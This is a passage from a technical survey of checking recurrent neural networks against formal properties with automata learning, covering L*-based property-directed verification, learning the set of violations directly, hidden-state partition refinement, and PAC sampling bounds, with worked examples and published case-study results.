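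Other researchers have since extended all or part of this scheme. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) applies the cycle of learning, model checking and validation to systems that respond with some randomness. Khmelnitsky and colleagues left very large or infinite alphabets to future work, for which they proposed register automata, which can store and compare data values. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) studies these automata and cites their work. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) also address such alphabets in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, but they extract automata from recorded runs of a recurrent network instead of querying it. Da Silva and Yovine (2026) take the learning step beyond recurrent networks in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language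 Acceptors*, learning models of nested languages from transformers' accept-or-reject answers alone.

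## Learning only the violations

PDV learns an automaton that imitates the network and searches it for forbidden words. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, skip the imitation and let L* learn the violations themselves. Let P be the set of words that the property permits. The target of learning is then

V = L(R) ∩ (Σ* \ P) = { w : R accepts w and w ∉ P },

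and the network meets the requirement exactly when V is empty. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend the method to every question that comes down to whether some set of words is empty.

This approach runs L* unchanged but with a different teacher. To answer a membership query, the teacher runs the network on the word, checks the word against the property, and returns 1 if the network accepts the word and the property forbids it. To answer an equivalence query, it draws random words and compares the hypothesis with its own answer on each. The procedure never builds an automaton of the whole network or searches a product automaton.

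In the earlier worked run, the property is "no bb", and the network wrongly accepts a word with bb if aa occurs after the last bb. L* first queries the empty word, a and b. None is a violation, so the first hypothesis has one rejecting state and accepts nothing. If the random words include the violation bbaa, L* adds it and its prefixes to the table, adds the suffixes a, aa and baa, and builds an automaton with five states. This automaton accepts every word in which aa occurs after a bb, including bbaabb, which the network correctly rejects. If a later sample contains bbaabb, L* adds a sixth state, and the automaton then accepts exactly the violations.

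The automaton for V has six states, more than the network's language needs (four) or the property needs (three). It has to track both at once, so in the worst case its size is the product of the two. Learning only the violations is a much smaller task than learning the network's whole language when there are no violations, but it can be a larger one when there are many.

### What each result establishes

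If the final automaton accepts any word, the network certainly violates the property. L* makes a state accepting only if the table holds a 1 for that state's prefix under the empty suffix. A cell holds a 1 only if the network accepted that cell's word and the property test rejected it. Every 1 therefore marks a real violation that the user can inspect.

The automaton as a whole is less reliable than the words in the table. If it passes the sampling test, a PAC guarantee with parameters ε and γ (Mayr and colleagues write δ for γ) limits how often it differs from V. A word the automaton accepts may still be harmless, as bbaabb was, so it needs to be run on the network before it is reported.

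V may not be regular, in which case L* may never finish, so Mayr and colleagues stop it at a preset number of states. Stopping early makes the description of the errors less accurate, but it doesn't change the verdict, because the violations already in the table are still violations.

If an empty automaton passes the test, violations are probably rare, which is the same guarantee that a favourable verdict from PDV gives. Learning adds almost nothing to this result. L* produces an empty automaton only while every cell of the table is 0. Once a sample contains a violation, the table contains a 1 and every later hypothesis accepts at least one word. An empty verdict therefore always comes from the first round, and means that there was no violation among the empty word, the single symbols and one batch of random words. Statistical model checking, the plain random testing described earlier, establishes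 the same thing. At ε = γ = 0.01, the batches in the published experiments contained 600 to 700 words.

### Properties that no automaton can express

The procedure uses the property only to classify one word at a time, so the property can be any program that halts on every word and answers yes or no. For this reason, Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe the method of Mayr's group as suitable for non-regular specifications. Their own method, PDV, needs the property as a DFA because its product search covers all the words of the hypothesis at once.

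The XML requirement that had to shrink for PDV can stand in full here, because an ordinary parser can serve as the property test.

Well-nested documents over a fixed set of tags form a context-free language, which a grammar with recursive rules can describe. No algorithm can decide, for every DFA and every context-free grammar, whether the grammar generates all the words that the DFA accepts. PDV's inclusion check therefore cannot be extended to context-free properties in general, even once the hypothesis is known. Mayr and colleagues instead check sampled words one at a time, so a favourable answer is only probably correct. They tested this method on a network trained to recognise balanced brackets of one type, with a filler symbol c. The network classified all 50,000 held-out words correctly. It also passed every run when they checked it against the grammar itself at ε = γ = 0.00005. Each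 run used about 240,000 random words and took 1.4 seconds on average.

When such a network fails, its errors may also be nested, and a DFA can only approximate nested errors. Da Silva and Yovine use the same kind of sampling test when learning tree automata, which can represent nesting.

The property can also be a second network. To compare networks N₁ and N₂, one learns the set of words that exactly one of them accepts, running both networks for each membership query. Mayr and colleagues trained N₁ on a standard benchmark language, the words with an even number of each of two letters, and N₂ on a subset of it. Both passed a check that they accept only words of the benchmark language, with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.0001. The comparison still returned a non-empty automaton, and the researchers found that N₂ rejects the empty word. L* always queries the empty word first, so no difference would have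 been easier to find. The same comparison could show how retraining or compressing a network changes what it accepts.

### Case studies

The following results come from the 2021 paper. Times are averages over five runs.

| Network | Property | ε | γ | First violation | Whole run | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log classifier | No log with an unfamiliar message type counts as normal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.6 s | 555 s | 7 states |
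| Log classifier | A normal log has at most five messages of types 4 and 21 together | 0.001 | 0.001 | none | 254 s | empty |
| Online shop | No purchase with an empty cart | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.7 s | 103 s | non-empty |
| DNA classifier | Accepted sequences contain a TATA-box | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | none | 868 s | empty |
| Cruise controller | The brake acts only after acceleration | 0.0001 | 0.01 | none | 0.5 s | empty |

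The log classifier has an LSTM layer of 128 values and was trained on about 4,900 normal logs of a distributed file system. It predicts each next message, and a log counts as normal if its predicted probability exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁷. On a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, the classifier accepted no abnormal logs. About a dozen of the 29 message types never occur in the training logs, and the first property requires the classifier to flag any log that contains one. Every run found violations. The seven-state automaton showed that the classifier accepts logs in which one of these message types appears among the first two messages.

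The fixed threshold is a likely cause. A log's probability is the product of its messages' probabilities, so short logs score higher. A log of two messages with a predicted probability of 0.001 each passes with 10⁻⁶, while a log of ten messages with a probability of 0.2 each fails with about 10⁻⁷. A test set of real logs would hardly reveal this.

The favourable verdict on types 4 and 21 may be weak evidence about the network. Suppose the random logs have ten messages, the length used in training, and all 29 types are equally likely. Only about one log in 57,000 then contains six or more messages of these two types, so any classifier, even one that accepts every log, would satisfy the property at ε = 0.001.

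**DNA classifier.** A TATA-box is a stretch of six positions near the start of a gene in which the letters A and T outnumber C and G. The researchers trained an LSTM on 16,455 human sequences of 50 letters until it classified all of them correctly, and wrote the property as a short Python program that counts letters. Every attempt to extract an automaton of the whole network timed out. The check for violations always finished, taking 5 seconds at ε = γ = 0.01 and 868 seconds at 0.0001. Both times work out to about 8 milliseconds per sampled word, so nearly all the time went into running the network.

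Sampling is far more informative here than for the logs. If the four letters are equally likely, about two thirds of random sequences lack a TATA-box, so roughly 70,000 of the 106,000 sampled sequences could have exposed an error, and none did. However, the samples were random DNA, which differs from real human sequences. Mayr and colleagues conclude that the network is a probably correct approximation of the property, but the check only finds sequences that the network wrongly accepts, so a network that rejected every sequence would also have passed.

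For the cruise controller, Mayr and colleagues compared learning the violations directly with extracting an automaton first and then checking it. Of the seven automata extracted within the 200-second limit, five violated the property, but the network rejected all the counterexamples the model checker returned. Mayr and colleagues also tested two million random words for each of these five automata and found none that violated the property in both the automaton and the network. Learning the violations directly found no violations in under a second.

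**Online shop.** The researchers planted errors in this network's training data to see whether the check would find them. The automaton showed that violations occurred whenever a user opened the product list during a session, which indicates the cause more clearly than a single word would. However, learning the violations of this property took 103 to 191 seconds on average at the three settings tested, compared with 8 to 36 seconds for an automaton of the whole network. A user who needs only a verdict can stop at the first 1 in the table, which appeared within four seconds on average at each setting.

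### When violations are rare

Before the first violation appears, the table contains only zeros and L* has nothing to generalise from. PDV has more to generalise from because it also learns from words that the network correctly accepts.

Suppose a network accepts exactly the words of even length over {a, b}, and the property forbids twenty b's in a row. PDV queries the network on the empty word, a, b, aa and ab, and obtains a two-state automaton for even length. The product search returns the word of twenty b's, and a sixth run of the network confirms the violation. A learner of V queries the empty word, a and b, gets 0 for all three, and must rely on sampling. Among random words of length 50, about one in 65,000 contains twenty b's in a row. A batch of 600 such words misses the violation 99 times out of 100, and the resulting verdict, "violations have probability below 0.01", is true but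 of little use.

Something similar happened in the experiments. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on two types of bracket and reached 99.646% accuracy, so it was known to make errors. They checked it five times against its own grammar at ε = γ = 0.005. One run took 122 seconds and the other four together took about 0.03 seconds, only enough time for a single batch of about 1,500 words. So four of the five runs evidently reported no violation in a faulty network, which the guarantee permits.

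It would help the learner to know whether a word can be extended to a violation. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) presents a variant of L* that learns the input languages of parsers. Many parsers report whether a rejected input could still be completed to a valid one, and the variant uses this information to learn with fewer queries than the original L*. A network doesn't provide this information. Finding out whether the empty word can be extended to a violation would already settle whether the network has any violation, which is the purpose of the check.

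The user can change the distribution. If a program can generate forbidden words directly, every sampled word tests the network. In the even-length example, about half of random words with a run of twenty b's would expose the fault. The bound ε then applies only to forbidden words, so it is a much stronger statement about the network.

### Choosing between the two procedures

PDV requires a DFA of manageable size for the property, so learning V is the method to use when the property is a grammar, a program or another network that has no such DFA. When one exists, PDV should come first, because it can use the network's ordinary behaviour to find rare violations. This recommendation is based on how the procedures work, since Khmelnitsky and colleagues did not include the method of Mayr's group in their experiments, and Mayr's group did not test PDV in either of its two papers.

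Learning V is preferable in two cases, even when a DFA exists. In the first case, the network is so irregular that PDV keeps correcting its hypothesis without reaching a verdict. A learner of V always finishes after one batch if the batch contains no violation, although the user then learns no more than a random test would show. (The timeouts on the DNA classifier do not show that PDV would have failed there, because they concern automata of the whole network, and a DFA with about 40 states can express the TATA-box rule.) In the second case, the user already knows that the network fails and wants to see the pattern. PDV stops at its first real violation, whereas a learner of V continues until it has an automaton for the errors. The two can also run in sequence. PDV finds a violation, and L* receives that word as the first counterexample to the empty hypothesis, so learning V can start without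 a random sample that happens to contain a violation.

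## Refining a partition of the network's hidden states

PDV and the learner of violations both use random words to find mistakes in a hypothesis, and both use only the network's outputs. But a recurrent network also has a hidden state after every symbol, and two words that lead to nearby hidden states often get the same outputs whatever continuation is added to both. Weiss and colleagues use this to search for counterexamples systematically. They group the hidden states into regions, treat each region as one state of a second automaton, and compare this automaton with the L* hypothesis. They aimed to extract a complete automaton, but their search also checks whether the hypothesis differs from the network, which PDV checks by sampling. The search is most useful late in learning, when the hypothesis and the network are so similar that random words rarely reveal a difference.

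### Two models of one network

A partition p assigns every hidden state to one of finitely many regions. The breadth-first procedure that Omlin and Giles used on their equal boxes turns any partition into a DFA, here called the abstraction. The first hidden state the procedure reaches in a region determines whether the region accepts and where its transitions lead. When a later word leads to the same region, the procedure does not explore further from there.

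The abstraction and the hypothesis H are two guesses at the same language, so if they differ on a word, at least one of them is wrong. Running the network on that word shows which. If H is wrong, L* receives the word as a counterexample. If the abstraction is wrong, some region contains hidden states that behave differently, and the method splits that region.

Splitting regions resembles CEGAR, but the abstraction, like Omlin and Giles's DFA, is not an over-approximation. A property that holds for the abstraction may therefore still fail for the network. A sound abstraction would have to account for every hidden state in a region, including those the search never visits.

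### The parallel search

L* always proposes a minimal DFA, so any two states of H give different answers for at least one continuation. If H and the abstraction are equivalent, each region must therefore correspond to exactly one state of H. (Several regions may correspond to the same state of H, because the abstraction need not be minimal.) The search builds this correspondence while it explores the network:

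1. Pair h₀ with the start state of H and put the pair in a queue.
2. Take the next pair from the queue, together with the word w that led to it. If the network and H classify w differently, stop and return w. This is a *classification conflict*.
3. If the search has already explored the region of this hidden state, go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, compute the next hidden state for each symbol, and let H read the same symbol. If the new hidden state lies in a region that already has a different partner in H, there is a *clustering conflict*. If not, add the new pair to the queue.
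5. When the queue is empty, accept H.

A classification conflict supplies a counterexample directly. In a clustering conflict, two words w₁ and w₂ lead to the same region but to different states of H, and either H or the partition may be at fault. Because H is minimal, there is a distinguishing suffix s such that H accepts exactly one of w₁·s and w₂·s. One can find a shortest such suffix by following both states of H in parallel until their classifications differ. The abstraction has to classify w₁·s and w₂·s alike, since it is in the same state after w₁ and after w₂. So the two models disagree on one of these words, and the network's answers settle the matter. Suppose H accepts w₁·s and rejects w₂·s:

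| Network on w₁·s | Network on w₂·s | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | rejects | H is right on both words, so the method splits the region |
| accepts | accepts | H is wrong on w₂·s, which goes to L* |
| rejects | rejects | H is wrong on w₁·s, which goes to L* |
| rejects | accepts | H is wrong on both words, and either can go to L* |

If several words reached the region before w₂ did, the method appends s to each of them and runs the network on each result. It splits the region only if H classifies all the results correctly. The split separates the hidden state after w₂ from the earlier ones, and the search restarts with the finer partition. When several counterexamples are available, Weiss and colleagues return the shortest. In their experiments, long counterexamples often made the hypothesis much larger without making it much more accurate elsewhere.

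Every correction is therefore based on how the network classifies words. A counterexample is a word that the network and H classify differently. A split requires a suffix that the network accepts from one hidden state and rejects from the other, which shows that the two states behave differently. A grid with fixed intervals, by contrast, separates hidden states whether or not they behave differently.

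A badly placed boundary also cannot introduce errors into the hypothesis. The partition only determines which words the search tries, and L* learns from how the network classifies them. L* never proposes more states than the smallest DFA for the network's language, so a larger hypothesis than expected is due to the network's behaviour, not the partition.

### A worked search

The network in the earlier example should reject every word containing bb, but it accepts again once aa has occurred after the last bb. In the second round, PDV's hypothesis was identical to the specification, with three states: N (the last symbol was not b), B (the last symbol was b) and X (bb has occurred). PDV then relied on a random sample to find the violation bbaa. The partition search could look for it as follows, starting with all hidden states in region 0.

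On the first pass, the empty word pairs region 0 with N. Reading a leads to the same pair, so there is no conflict. Reading b leads to region 0 and B, which is a clustering conflict because region 0 is already paired with N. The suffix b distinguishes N from B, because H accepts b and rejects bb. The network also accepts b and rejects bb, so H is correct on both words, and the split moves the hidden state after b into a new region 1.

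In the second pass, b pairs region 1 with B. Suppose that the hidden state after ba lies in region 0, which is consistent with the existing pairings, and that the one after bb lies in region 1. H is in state X after bb, so region 1 is now paired with both B and X. The empty suffix distinguishes these states, since H accepts b and rejects bb. The network does the same, so the algorithm splits region 1 and puts the hidden state after bb in region 2.

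In the third pass, the word bb pairs region 2 with X. Suppose bbb also leads to region 2, which is consistent with this pairing. The next step depends on which region contains the hidden state after bba.

- *It lies in region 2, with bb.* H is in state X after bba, so there is no conflict. The search has already explored region 2 and does not extend bba. The queue empties and the search accepts H, although the network accepts bbaa.
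- *It lies in region 1, with b.* Region 1 then has the partners B and X. The network accepts b and rejects bba, so the search splits the region and bba gets a region of its own. The next pass extends bba and reaches bbaa, which the network accepts and H rejects. L* receives bbaa as a counterexample.

In the first case, the three regions and the three states of H describe the same wrong language. The symbol a leads from the hidden state after bb back to region 2, but from the hidden state after bba it leads to a hidden state that the network accepts. The abstraction contains only the first move. Agreement between the two models therefore does not prove that either equals the network. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a guarantee to future work.

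The search is fast but can miss errors because a complete pass over k regions with an alphabet of m symbols computes only k · m new hidden states, six in this example. Repeating the pass with the same partition and hypothesis gives the same result, so extra time does not help once the search has accepted the hypothesis. Random sampling tries new words each time, so it can still find errors that the search missed because of the partition.

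### Where to draw the boundary

A split has to separate one hidden state h from a set C of other hidden states in the same region and leave earlier splits in place. A decision tree can store the resulting partition, with a boundary at each inner node and a region at each leaf. To find the region of a hidden state, one starts at the root and checks at each inner node which side of the boundary the state lies on. If the tree is unbalanced, this can take almost as many steps as there are regions.

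Weiss and colleagues use a support vector machine (SVM) for every split after the first. An SVM separates two sets of points with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Theirs uses a Gaussian kernel, which measures how close two hidden states x and y are by exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where γ is one divided by the number of dimensions. The kernel lets the boundary curve around h and include nearby hidden states, which probably behave like h. Each split adds exactly one region, however many dimensions the hidden state has. The SVM sometimes fails to separate h from all of C, but this is acceptable because the hidden states left on h's side cause another conflict, and another split, if the search meets them again.

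The first split is aggressive, creating many regions at once. It selects the d dimensions in which h differs most from the mean of C and divides each one halfway between h's value and the mean. All the published experiments use d = 10, which gives up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions. The idea comes from Omlin and Giles, but they divide every dimension.

**Hyperplane.** In 2025, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replaced the SVM with a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting hidden states h₁ and h₂. Its normal vector z, midpoint m and offset c are

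z = h₂ − h₁,  m = (h₁ + h₂)/2,  c = −z · m,

and the sign of z · h + c shows on which side a hidden state h lies. For h₁ = (0.2, 0.9) and h₂ = (0.8, 0.1), the normal vector is (0.6, −0.8) and the midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). The offset is therefore −(0.3 − 0.4) = 0.1. The signed values are

- for h₁: 0.6 · 0.2 − 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.5
- for h₂: 0.6 · 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5

The two values always have opposite signs, so the boundary separates any two distinct hidden states. It groups every other hidden state in the region with the nearer of the two.

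Suppose that h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states after b and bb in the worked search. If the hidden state after bba is (0.7, 0.3), its value is 0.28, so it is grouped with bb and the search misses the violation. If it is (0.3, 0.4), its value is −0.04, which puts it just on the side of b, and the search finds the violation. An aggressive split with d = 2 on the same pair would cut both dimensions at 0.5 and create four regions. The point (0.3, 0.4) would then immediately get its own region, while (0.7, 0.3) would still share one with bb.

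A hyperplane takes little memory and computation, since it needs only one number per dimension and an offset. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel has to compare each new hidden state with several stored ones. But the SVM takes all of C into account, while the hyperplane is computed from only two points. When a region contains accepting and rejecting hidden states, Wickramasinghe and colleagues draw a boundary between the one that conflicts with the others and the mean of those others. Some of the others may lie on the wrong side of that boundary and require further splits.

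**k-means** clustering divides a sample of hidden states into k groups, each centered on its mean. Some older extraction methods used these groups as their final partition, so the result depended on choosing a good k beforehand. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tried the groups as a starting partition that later splits could refine. They chose k with the elbow method, which stops adding groups when another would barely reduce the distances to the means, and got between two and five groups per network.

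### Results on small regular languages

Weiss and colleagues first tested their method on the Tomita languages, seven regular languages over {0, 1} that have served as a benchmark since 1982. One contains all words without 000, and another all words with an even number of each symbol. None needs an automaton with more than five states. The researchers trained a two-layer GRU network with a hidden size of 100 on each language, and the method extracted the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. This result shows that the search works, but it doesn't show that the search is needed, because random words would probably also have exposed most wrong hypotheses for such simple languages.

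The second test used randomly generated languages of three kinds: five states over three letters, five states over five letters, and ten states over three letters. The researchers trained three networks for each combination of language kind, architecture (LSTM or GRU) and hidden size (50, 100 or 500), for a total of 54. Every network classified its training words perfectly and reached at least 99.9% accuracy on random test words. If an extraction reached the 30-second time limit, the last L* hypothesis counted as the result.

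In 36 of the 54 cases, the extracted automaton was identical to the one behind the training data. Recovery was more frequent for larger networks:

| Hidden size | Networks | Target recovered | Automaton too large | Automaton too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 18 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 500 | 18 | 17 | 0 | 1 |

The 16 oversized automata, the largest with 155 states, show that the networks they were extracted from did not learn their target languages exactly, despite near-perfect test results. No network with hidden size 500 produced an oversized automaton, which may mean that these largest networks learned more accurately. But they also run more slowly, and at least eight of their 18 extractions hit the time limit, so in those cases the search may have ended before finding their errors.

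Extractions that did not finish still produced useful approximations. In 16 of the 18 combinations of network type, hidden size and language type, the automata agreed with their networks on an average of more than 99.7% of random words, even words of 1,000 symbols. The two exceptions were the combinations with an undersized automaton.

For comparison, the researchers applied Omlin and Giles's method to the same networks with two intervals per dimension, the coarsest possible setting. After 1,000 seconds, it had not produced a complete DFA. The partial DFAs often had more than 60,000 states, but they were missing so many transitions that they could classify almost no words of 1,000 symbols. On the words they did cover, they often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time.

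That agreement may mean little. Weiss and colleagues suspect that, with so many boxes, almost every hidden state the method explored had its own box. Their results from a shorter, 50-second run support this. For LSTMs with a hidden size of 500 and five-state languages over three letters, the partial DFAs had about 590 states and covered all words of five letters but none of ten. There are 364 words of up to five letters and 1,093 of up to six, so the method had merged hardly any words into shared states. The result was close to a list of the network's answers, which provides no information about longer words.

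The partition search can find a counterexample even when a hypothesis looks right, as it did for another of their networks. The target language consisted of words in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with repetitions and lower-case letters allowed in between. The network, an LSTM, classified all 20,000 training words and 2,000 test words correctly. After 9.5 seconds of extraction, L* proposed exactly the automaton of the target language. After another 85 seconds of exploring and splitting, the search returned the word aca11, which the network accepts although the digits 2 to 5 are missing. If the target automaton had been the specification in a PDV run, this hypothesis would have satisfied it, and the verdict would have depended entirely on finding such a word. The search also found counterexamples that random sampling missed for languages whose accepted words rarely occur by chance,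 such as balanced parentheses.

### Tests of hyperplanes and k-means

Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained one LSTM and one GRU on each of the seven Tomita languages and 20 other regular languages over two or three letters. Each network had a single layer of 16 units. They compared each extracted automaton with its network on all words of up to 15 letters for two-letter alphabets and up to ten letters for three-letter alphabets. Extraction stopped after ten seconds, after more than ten splits without a counterexample, or when the words under test were more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample, whichever came first.

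The automaton matched the network on the test words for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. The published scores are rounded to two decimals, so for a two-letter alphabet, an automaton could have about 300 mismatches among 65,535 words and still get a perfect accuracy score. This matters when checking a property, because a single mismatch can be a violation.

One of the two LSTM failures was on the language of words whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. An automaton for this language needs 32 states to remember the last five symbols. When time ran out, the hypothesis had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68% of the words. In the other failure, the hypothesis agreed with the network on 94% of the words, but mostly on words that both reject. Its F1 score, which measures how well the automaton identifies the words the network accepts, was only 0.19 out of 1, so it is nearly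 useless for checking what the network accepts.

An extracted automaton can match the network even when the network has learned the language incorrectly. For the Tomita language of words with an even number of each symbol, half of the words that the LSTM accepted were not in the language. The extracted automaton reproduced the LSTM's behaviour, including these errors, as a model used for verification should.

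Replacing only the hyperplanes with SVMs made extraction slower. The last counterexample or split came earlier with hyperplanes for 23 of the 27 LSTMs, after a median of 0.98 seconds compared with 1.74 for SVMs. For GRUs, hyperplanes were faster in 20 of 27 cases. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.042). Total running times are less informative because most runs continued until the ten-second limit.

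This comparison does not show which kind of split finds more errors in a search like that of Weiss and colleagues. The hyperplane method does not explore transitions between regions. It goes through the words over the alphabet one by one, runs the network on each, and compares the network's output with the hypothesis and with the label of the region. Since the network runs on every word anyway, comparing its outputs directly with the hypothesis would reveal the same mistakes without any partition. The partition also does not reduce the number of words to test, whereas the parallel search stops following a branch when it reaches a region it has already explored. The timings therefore mainly measure how long each kind of split takes, on hidden states with far fewer dimensions than those in the earlier experiments.

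Starting from k-means clusters did not significantly increase speed (p = 0.97). It reduced the number of later splits, but computing the clusters took up the time saved. The total time fell from 10 to 2.9 seconds for the LSTM trained on words without 000, but rose from 0.2 to 1.9 seconds for the one trained on words made up only of 1s. The accuracy of the automata hardly changed, so clustering is optional for small networks.

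The refinement step may also be useful beyond DFAs. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud propose using it for networks that output a number instead of accepting or rejecting an input, but they have not yet tested it.

### Accepting a hypothesis too early

The parallel search is most likely to accept a wrong hypothesis at the beginning, when both models are small. If H has a single state, every word leads to that state, so a clustering conflict cannot occur and the search never splits a region. Starting from one region, it tests only the empty word and the single symbols. The network in the worked example accepts all of these, so the search would accept the automaton that accepts every word, although the network rejects bb.

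Weiss and colleagues take two precautions. First, they test every hypothesis against one word that the network accepts and one that it rejects, both as short as possible. Any single-state automaton misclassifies at least one of them. In the example, the rejected word bb would force L* to continue. Second, they make the aggressive first split at the first clustering conflict, so that hidden states with different behaviour are less likely to remain in the same region.

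Even with both precautions, one of the 54 extractions from random languages ended too early. The network was an LSTM with a hidden size of 100, trained on a language with five states over three letters. The search accepted an automaton with only two states within the time limit, so nothing in the run indicated a problem. If the other two automata in the same group were perfect, the published averages imply that this one disagreed with its network on about a fifth of random words.

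An error of this size is easy to detect, since 20 random words have about a 99% chance of exposing an automaton that is wrong on one word in five. Weiss and colleagues recommend increasing d when sampling shows that the automaton is too simple. Each additional dimension can double the number of regions, so d = 12 allows up to 4,096. They found that a d between seven and ten was usually enough without making the search too slow. The mistake in the worked search, where bba shares a region with bb, is harder to detect. The hypothesis is wrong only on words in which aa follows bb, so a handful of short random words can easily miss it.

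### Using the search in a property check

The partition search fits into step 4 of PDV, where the hypothesis satisfies the specification and the procedure looks for a word that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. Running the search before random sampling helps because it can quickly find counterexamples that are rare among random words. If it finds none, the random sample still provides the PAC guarantee, which agreement between the two models cannot provide. As with sampled words, every counterexample is worth checking against the specification immediately.

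The search requires access to the network's hidden states, while the rest of PDV needs only the network's accept-or-reject answers. Someone who can see only those answers has to rely on sampling or another form of testing.

If time runs out, the automaton to check is the last L* hypothesis. The abstraction built from the hidden states is also a DFA, but Weiss and colleagues found that it was often less accurate. They suspect that L* does better because the suffixes in its observation table test how a state behaves several symbols ahead. The abstraction uses only each region's classification and immediate successors. If the last hypothesis satisfies the specification, the network may still have violations that the interrupted search did not reach.

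## Deciding when the automaton is close enough to the network

A membership query takes one run of the network, but an equivalence query covers infinitely many words. As Wickramasinghe and colleagues point out, no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent network and a DFA accept the same language. The partition search finds some differences but cannot show that none remain. Every practical check therefore relies on a finite set of test words, and the reliability of its result depends on how many words there are and where they come from.

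### How many random words a test needs

Let the error of a hypothesis H be the total probability of the words that the network accepts and H rejects, under the distribution from which the test draws. If the error is at least ε, each random word exposes a mismatch with probability at least ε. The probability that m independent words all miss it is at most

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

A hypothesis with an error rate above ε passes a single test of m = (1/ε) · ln(1/γ) words with probability at most γ. For ε = γ = 5 · 10⁻⁴, m is about 15,200.

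The loop, however, tests one hypothesis after another and stops at the first that passes, so every round gives a bad hypothesis another chance to be lucky. Suppose each test has the fixed size that belongs to γ = 0.01. After 100 bad hypotheses, the chance that at least one has passed can be as high as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The standard remedy, which goes back to Angluin, gives the i-th test only γ/2ⁱ of the permitted failure probability. The shares γ/2, γ/4, γ/8 and so on never add up to more than γ, and the i-th test needs

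mᵢ = (1/ε) · (ln(1/γ) + i · ln 2)

words. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use this formula in PDV. At their settings, the first test takes about 16,600 words and the tenth about 29,100, since each round adds about 1,400. The words must be fresh each time. L* has already corrected the hypothesis with the help of the earlier ones, so those no longer test it independently.

For statistical model checking (SMC), the same researchers give a different size, ln(2/γ)/(2ε²), which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. At the same settings this is about 16.6 million words, exactly 1/(2ε) = 1,000 times the size of PDV's first test. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an observed frequency can lie from the true probability, whatever that probability is. It would also serve to estimate a violation rate of 30% to within ε. SMC has no use for this, because it stops at the first violation and makes a statistical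 claim only if it has seen none. For that case the simpler bound is enough, and by that bound 16.6 million words without a violation would establish an ε of about 5 · 10⁻⁷. (The printed proof for SMC exchanges ε and γ in the formula. The pseudocode has them in the right places.)

### Dependence on the distribution

By default, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generate a word letter by letter and stop with a fixed probability p before each new letter. A word w = a₁…aₙ then has the probability

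Pr(w) = p(a₁) · … · p(aₙ) · (1 − p)ⁿ · p,

where p(a) is the probability of the letter a. The mean length is 1/p − 1. With five equally likely letters and p = 0.01, words have 99 letters on average, and one particular ten-letter word has a probability of 0.2¹⁰ · 0.99¹⁰ · 0.01, or about 9 · 10⁻¹⁰.

Suppose that a network violates its specification on a single word. The chance that PDV's first test of 16,600 words misses it depends heavily on the word's length:

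| Length of the violation | Probability of the word | Chance that the test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 · 10⁻⁴ | 0.15% |
| 3 | 7.8 · 10⁻⁵ | 28% |
| 4 | 1.5 · 10⁻⁵ | 77% |
| 10 | 9.3 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.998% |

All four words have probabilities below ε = 5 · 10⁻⁴, so the network could accept any of them without violating the guarantee. A sample of 16.6 million words would miss the ten-letter word 98 times out of 100. Changing the stopping probability hardly helps, because no value raises the probability of that word above 4 · 10⁻⁹.

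The bound also allows many violations. About 540,000 ten-letter words, 5.5% of all words of that length, have a combined probability below ε in the test. If the inputs in use are uniformly distributed ten-letter words, the network could therefore fail on one in 18 and still meet the bound. More generally, if no word is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the probability of a violation in use is below c · ε. In this example, c is about 110.

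The extreme case is an adversary who submits one chosen word, w. Then c is 1/Pr(w), about a billion for the ten-letter word, and c · ε is far above 1, so the bound rules out no error rate. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, warns that PAC figures can give "a false sense of security" when the sampling distribution does not match how a system is used.

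### How strong "satisfied" is

One might expect the automaton to make PDV's verdict "satisfied" stronger than the result of plain random testing, but it does not.

PDV gives this verdict only when L(H) ⊆ L(A), which means that H rejects every violation. Any violation in the sample would therefore have appeared as a mismatch between the network and H, so passing the test implies that the sample contained no violations. Running the network and A on the same words, without learning an automaton, would also have found no violations and supported the same ε and γ.

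Direct testing is even slightly cheaper, because it needs only one test of 15,200 words.

The argument also shows that the verdict on the property would keep its guarantee even if every test used the same number of words, (1/ε) · ln(1/γ). PDV cannot report "satisfied" once L* has received a violation, so a favourable verdict implies that PDV drew no violation in any round. But H would no longer be guaranteed to approximate the network, which matters to anyone who wants to keep using the automaton.

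The loop finds short violations quickly and gives the user an automaton to inspect, but it doesn't strengthen the statistical guarantee. If the product search tries several hypotheses and finds no real violation, that is some evidence that the network satisfies the property, but ε and γ don't measure how strong that evidence is.

### Drawing words from the hypothesis or the network

Because mismatches become rare as H improves, it matters where the test looks for them. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran PDV on their 138 specifications with three sources of test words and a limit of 300 seconds per run:

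| Source of test words | Specifications with a mistake found | Average time | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random distribution | 94 | 89 s | 14,647 |
| Hypothesis automaton | 109 | 37.6 s | 12,857 |
| Network's output score | 30 | 176.6 s | 34,260 |

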